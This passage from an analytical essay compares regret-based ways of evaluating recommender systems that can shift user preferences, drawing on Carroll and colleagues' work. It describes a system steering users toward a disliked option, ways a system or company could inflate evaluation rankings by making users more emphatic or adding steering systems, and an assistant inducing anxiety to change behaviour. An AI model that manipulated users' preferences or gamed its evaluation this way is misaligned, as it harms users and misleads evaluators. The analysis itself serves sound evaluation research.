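| All three | Worst case | 54 | 60 | 60 |
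| All three | Average | 28 | 40 | 26 |

With the first two histories, System 3 has the lowest worst-case regret and the lowest average regret. When the steered history is added, System 1 has the lowest worst-case regret, while System 3 still has the lowest average regret. The systems' choices are the same in every row, so which system scores best depends on the set of histories and on whether regret is averaged or taken at its worst.

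System 1's worst-case win over System 3, by 54 to 60, also depends on its mistake of showing C in the first round. If it had shown A instead, its regret would have fallen from 24 to 18 under the initial preferences and from 6 to 0 under the no-system history. But its regret under the steered preferences would have risen to 60, leaving all three systems tied in the worst case.

This would matter more if a developer trained a system to minimise worst-case regret over all three histories. The lowest worst-case regret possible is 33. One way to achieve it is to show A in rounds 1 to 4, C in rounds 5 to 9 and A again in round 10, which gives regrets of 30, 33 and 30 under the three histories. A system that did this would spend half its rounds showing C, the option users like least unless somebody has steered them.

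### Choosing the histories

The other five possible sets give further verdicts:

| Histories in the set | Lowest worst-case regret | Lowest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Initial only | System 3 (0) | System 3 (0) |
| No-system only | System 1 (6) | System 1 (6) |
| Steered only | System 2 (0) | System 2 (0) |
| Initial and steered | System 1 (54) | Systems 2 and 3 (30) |
| No-system and steered | System 1 (54) | Systems 1 and 2 (30) |

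Every system has the lowest regret under some preference history, so whoever chooses the set of histories can choose which system wins. A developer shouldn't choose the set alone for its own product. An independent evaluator can choose it with advice from users, and should publish it before anyone calculates regret.

Each history also needs a reason for being included. Some histories represent uncertainty about facts, such as when the user would have come to prefer B without a system. If the user would have switched in round 8 instead of round 5, the no-system regrets would be 15 for System 1 and 9 for System 3, which reverses their order. Evidence from people who don't have the system can help decide between these possibilities.

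An evaluator can decide which evidence to collect by borrowing an idea from *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020). The robot in that paper asks the user to compare two paths that are both still plausible, choosing the pair for which mistaking one for the other would cause the most regret. An evaluator could similarly concentrate on the facts that would change the ranking most. Finding out whether the user would have switched in round 5 or round 8 is worth some effort here, because the answer determines which system ranks first.

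Other histories reflect a disagreement about which preferences should count. More data about the user won't resolve that disagreement, and steered histories are the hardest case.

The strongest reason to leave out steered histories is that a system would otherwise get credit for preferences it created. Including them can also distort the comparison between other systems. In the example, adding the steered history changes the worst-case ranking of Systems 1 and 3, although neither would have steered anyone towards C. A company could exploit this by entering an extra system that steers users towards whatever its main product shows.

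But System 3 influenced its user too. Without it, the user would have come to prefer B, so System 3 produced the history in which the user keeps the initial preferences for all ten rounds. If an evaluator excludes every history that results from a system's influence, only the no-system history remains, and System 1 wins under that history. An evaluator who still wants to score against the initial preferences therefore needs a separate justification, such as that the user stated them before any system acted.

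Excluding all steered preferences can also be unfair to the user. The literature student who learned to enjoy difficult novels may have good reasons for the new taste. And if System 2 has already been running for a year, its users really do want C now, so an evaluator who ignores this is overriding their current preferences in favour of their past ones.

An evaluator can't tell from the utilities alone which steered preferences are legitimate, as the identical payoffs for Bob and Diana showed. Carroll and colleagues expect this to be a practical problem on social media, where one objective has to cover influence over hobbies, travel and political parties. The evaluator also needs other information, including whether users asked for the change and how the system brought it about.

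### Choosing the weights

When the histories represent uncertainty about facts, the weights can be probabilities. Suppose the evidence suggests an 80 percent chance that the user would have switched in round 5 and a 20 percent chance of a switch in round 8. The expected no-system regret is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.8 for System 1 and 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 9 = 16.2 for System 3.

Probabilities don't make sense for a dispute between initial and later preferences, because the user did hold the initial ones and might later hold the others. The weights instead express how much authority each should have. If the initial preferences have weight w and the no-system history has the rest, then

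average regret of System 1 = 24w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 18w

average regret of System 3 = 18(1 − w) = 18 − 18w

With equal weights, the ranking of the systems can depend on how the evaluator divides up the list. Suppose the evaluator lists the initial preferences once and the no-system history as three almost identical versions. The initial preferences then count for a quarter instead of a half. The average regret becomes 10.5 for System 1 and 13.5 for System 3, so System 1 ranks first. To avoid this, an evaluator can first average over the versions of the no-system history, then give the result a single weight.

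Which system has the lowest average regret also depends on the steered history's weight. If the initial and no-system histories share the remaining weight equally, System 3 has the lowest average until that weight reaches about 46 percent, and System 2 has the lowest above that. System 1 never has the lowest average, although it has the lowest worst-case regret over the same three histories.

Pettigrew's proposal to weight a person's different selves lets an evaluator express these choices, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that weights and utilities can be cleanly separated. Bob's score of −100 for conspiracy content may already reflect how little he wants a future conspiracy theorist's happiness to count. If so, an evaluator who also gave the conspiracy theorist's preferences a low weight would count the same objection twice.

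The worst-case rule needs no weights, and listing a history twice doesn't affect it. But one extreme history can determine the result, however unlikely that history is.

### Whether utilities at different times share a scale

Both rules compare regrets calculated from different utility functions. This makes sense only if a loss of 6 under the initial preferences is as bad as a loss of 6 under the steered ones.

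Suppose the steered user expresses everything 20 percent more strongly, with utilities of 2.4, 2.4 and 9.6 instead of 2, 2 and 8. They still prefer the same option, but under the steered preferences the regrets of Systems 1 and 3 rise to 64.8 and 72, so System 2 now has the lowest worst-case regret, at 60. If the steered utilities double, System 2 also has the lowest average, at 40, compared with 46 for each of the others. A system could therefore improve its ranking by making users more emphatic.

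Carroll and colleagues considered including minimax regret among their objectives and were confident that it would run into this problem. They argue that comparisons across utility functions could always be set up to favour manipulation. They also note that adding utilities across time is contested, even for a single person. John Harsanyi, one of the economists they discuss, simply assumed in 1953 that utilities before and after a change in taste are comparable.

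Using regret instead of reward removes part of the difficulty. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person at first values inaction at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence changes those values to 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction, but a system that maximises real-time reward will influence them anyway, because the influenced person values both options more highly. Under either version, regret is 0 for inaction and 5 for influence, so minimising regret leads to the choice both prefer. But regret still depends on how strongly each version prefers one option to the other.

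Wilde and colleagues use a ratio that cancels differences in strength. They define the regret of a robot's path as its cost divided by the cost of the best path, both calculated with the same weights.

| Change to the costs | Chosen path | Best path | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Double every cost | 24 | 20 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Add 10 to every cost | 22 | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |

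The ratio works only if zero means the same thing under every utility function. This is plausible for path length, but less so for a viewer's enjoyment of a film.

Neither change affects the relative regret introduced earlier, which divides regret by the range of the utility function. But relative regret treats someone who barely cares about the options as having as much at stake as someone who cares deeply, and it depends on options that nobody chose.

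In the example, every utility function has a range of 6, so dividing by the range doesn't affect the ranking. Now suppose the catalogue also contains option D, which no system ever shows. Users value it at −4 under the initial preferences and the no-system history, but at 2 after steering. The range doubles to 12 under the first two histories, which halves the relative regrets there.

| Relative regret | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
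|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| No-system history | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Steered preferences | 9.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Worst case | 9.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

System 2 now wins under both rules because of an option that all three systems avoided.

An evaluator could instead try to measure strength of preference in a common unit, for instance by asking users at each date how long they would wait to get A rather than C. This assumes that a minute of waiting matters equally at both dates. Experiments by Ariely and colleagues with unpleasant sounds also suggest that an arbitrary first question can strongly influence how people make such trade-offs.

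### Comparing each system with inaction

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that needs no common scale. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every utility function that the person could reach,

expected total utility of the policy ≥ expected total utility of inaction

A utility function is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it. Each comparison applies a single function to the whole run, so rescaling that function doesn't change the result.

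The test resembles a condition in game theory called individual rationality, which requires that nobody in a deal would rather leave it. Pettigrew proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the person considers it beneficial both before and after. With this test, Carroll and colleagues extend his proposal to policies with many steps and to every set of preferences the person could have come to hold.

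To apply the test to the three systems, suppose inaction means the user gets a random option each round. When a system and inaction are compared under the same utility function, the best available total is the same for both. The system therefore passes if its regret is no higher than inaction's in every row.

| Utility function for all ten rounds | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
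| Initial, favouring A | 24 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Later, favouring B | 15 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Steered, favouring C | 54 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

No system passes. System 2 fails under the first two functions, and the other systems fail under the steered one. Systems 1 and 3 would pass without the steered function, but the evaluator can't drop it because it is reachable, and excluding it as illegitimate would require the kind of judgement the test was designed to avoid.

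The test often permits only inaction. In four of the paper's five small examples, including those of Bob, Diana and Derek the reluctant poet, the recommended policy is the default. Each of the three has one set of preferences that opposes the influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider whether to build a system that can't pass the test.

In their career example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either. Taylor would prefer either career to being stuck, whether judging as the undecided person, the cook or the teacher, so the test allows the system to persuade Taylor towards either one. But the cook would rather be a cook and the teacher would rather be a teacher, and the test doesn't rank one career above the other.

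To choose among the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues also require Pareto efficiency. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other passing policy is at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD. In Taylor's case, it rules out inaction but still leaves both careers. They break such ties arbitrarily and suggest that future work might use methods from social choice theory to share the gains fairly among a person's selves, though some of those methods would again need a common scale.

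Efficiency can favour lock-in. If the evaluator drops the steered function from the three-system example, System 1 passes but isn't efficient, because showing A instead of C in the first round would reduce its regret to 18 and 12. System 3 stopped its user from coming to prefer B, but it still passes, because always showing A is no worse than a random choice even for someone who prefers B. It is also efficient, because showing anything else would increase its regret under the initial preferences.

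The baseline matters here as well. If users without a system would have picked their favourite each round, inaction would have regrets of 18 and 12 under the first two functions. Neither System 1 nor System 3 would pass, even if the test left out the steered function.

The test can also allow questionable influence. In the dehydration example, ParetoUD permits the assistant to make Charlie anxious enough to aim for three units of water a day, so that he drinks two. Whether his target is two, three or four units, drinking two is closer to it than drinking one. The comparison doesn't count his extra anxiety, because the anxiety that comes with each target is the same whether or not the assistant acts. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

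An evaluator could make the test stricter by including preferences that the person could never reach, such as those they would have if they knew everything relevant. Each extra utility function adds a comparison in which a system could fail. It also makes efficiency easier to satisfy, since any rival policy has to match the system under that function too.

### Reporting the results

A single worst-case or average figure hides most of this, so an evaluator should publish the regret of every system under every history, along with the regret of inaction. The evaluator should also state whether each history comes from a questionnaire, an estimate or an assumption. Self-scored regret can appear beside these figures, labelled as the system's assessment of itself.

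System 2 has the highest regret under both the initial preferences and the no-system history, so no weighting of the two can give it the lowest regret. Systems 1 and 3 each have the lowest regret under one of them, so their ranking depends on the weights, and the evaluator should report it as unsettled.

The report should also cover measurement error. When an evaluator subtracts one system's regret from another's, the best available utility cancels in each round, leaving only the values of the two chosen options. If each estimated utility is within δ of the truth, the difference can be wrong by at most 2δ in each round where the choices differ. Systems 1 and 3 choose differently in seven rounds, so the total error is at most 14δ. Measurement error therefore can't reverse System 1's lead of 12 under the no-system history if δ is below about 0.86, on a scale where the utilities run from 2 to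 8.

The evaluator should also report any histories they excluded, why they excluded them, and what the results would have been with them included. For example, an evaluator might say that they left the steered preferences out of the main comparison because System 2 created them without its users' knowledge, and that including them would give System 1 the lowest worst-case regret.

Finally, the evaluator can list the assumptions that would reverse a ranking and how far each would have to change:

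| Assumption | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial and no-system histories have equal weight | System 3 has the lowest average regret | System 1 wins if the initial preferences have a weight below one-third |
| Users would come to prefer B in round 5 without a system | System 1 has the lowest no-system regret | System 3 wins if they would switch after round 7 |
| Steered utilities are on the same scale as the others | System 1 has the lowest worst-case regret over all three histories | System 2 wins if steered utilities are over 11 percent stronger |

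A comparison group could provide evidence about when users would come to prefer B. The weights and the scale are partly value judgements, so the evaluator should say who chose them and why.
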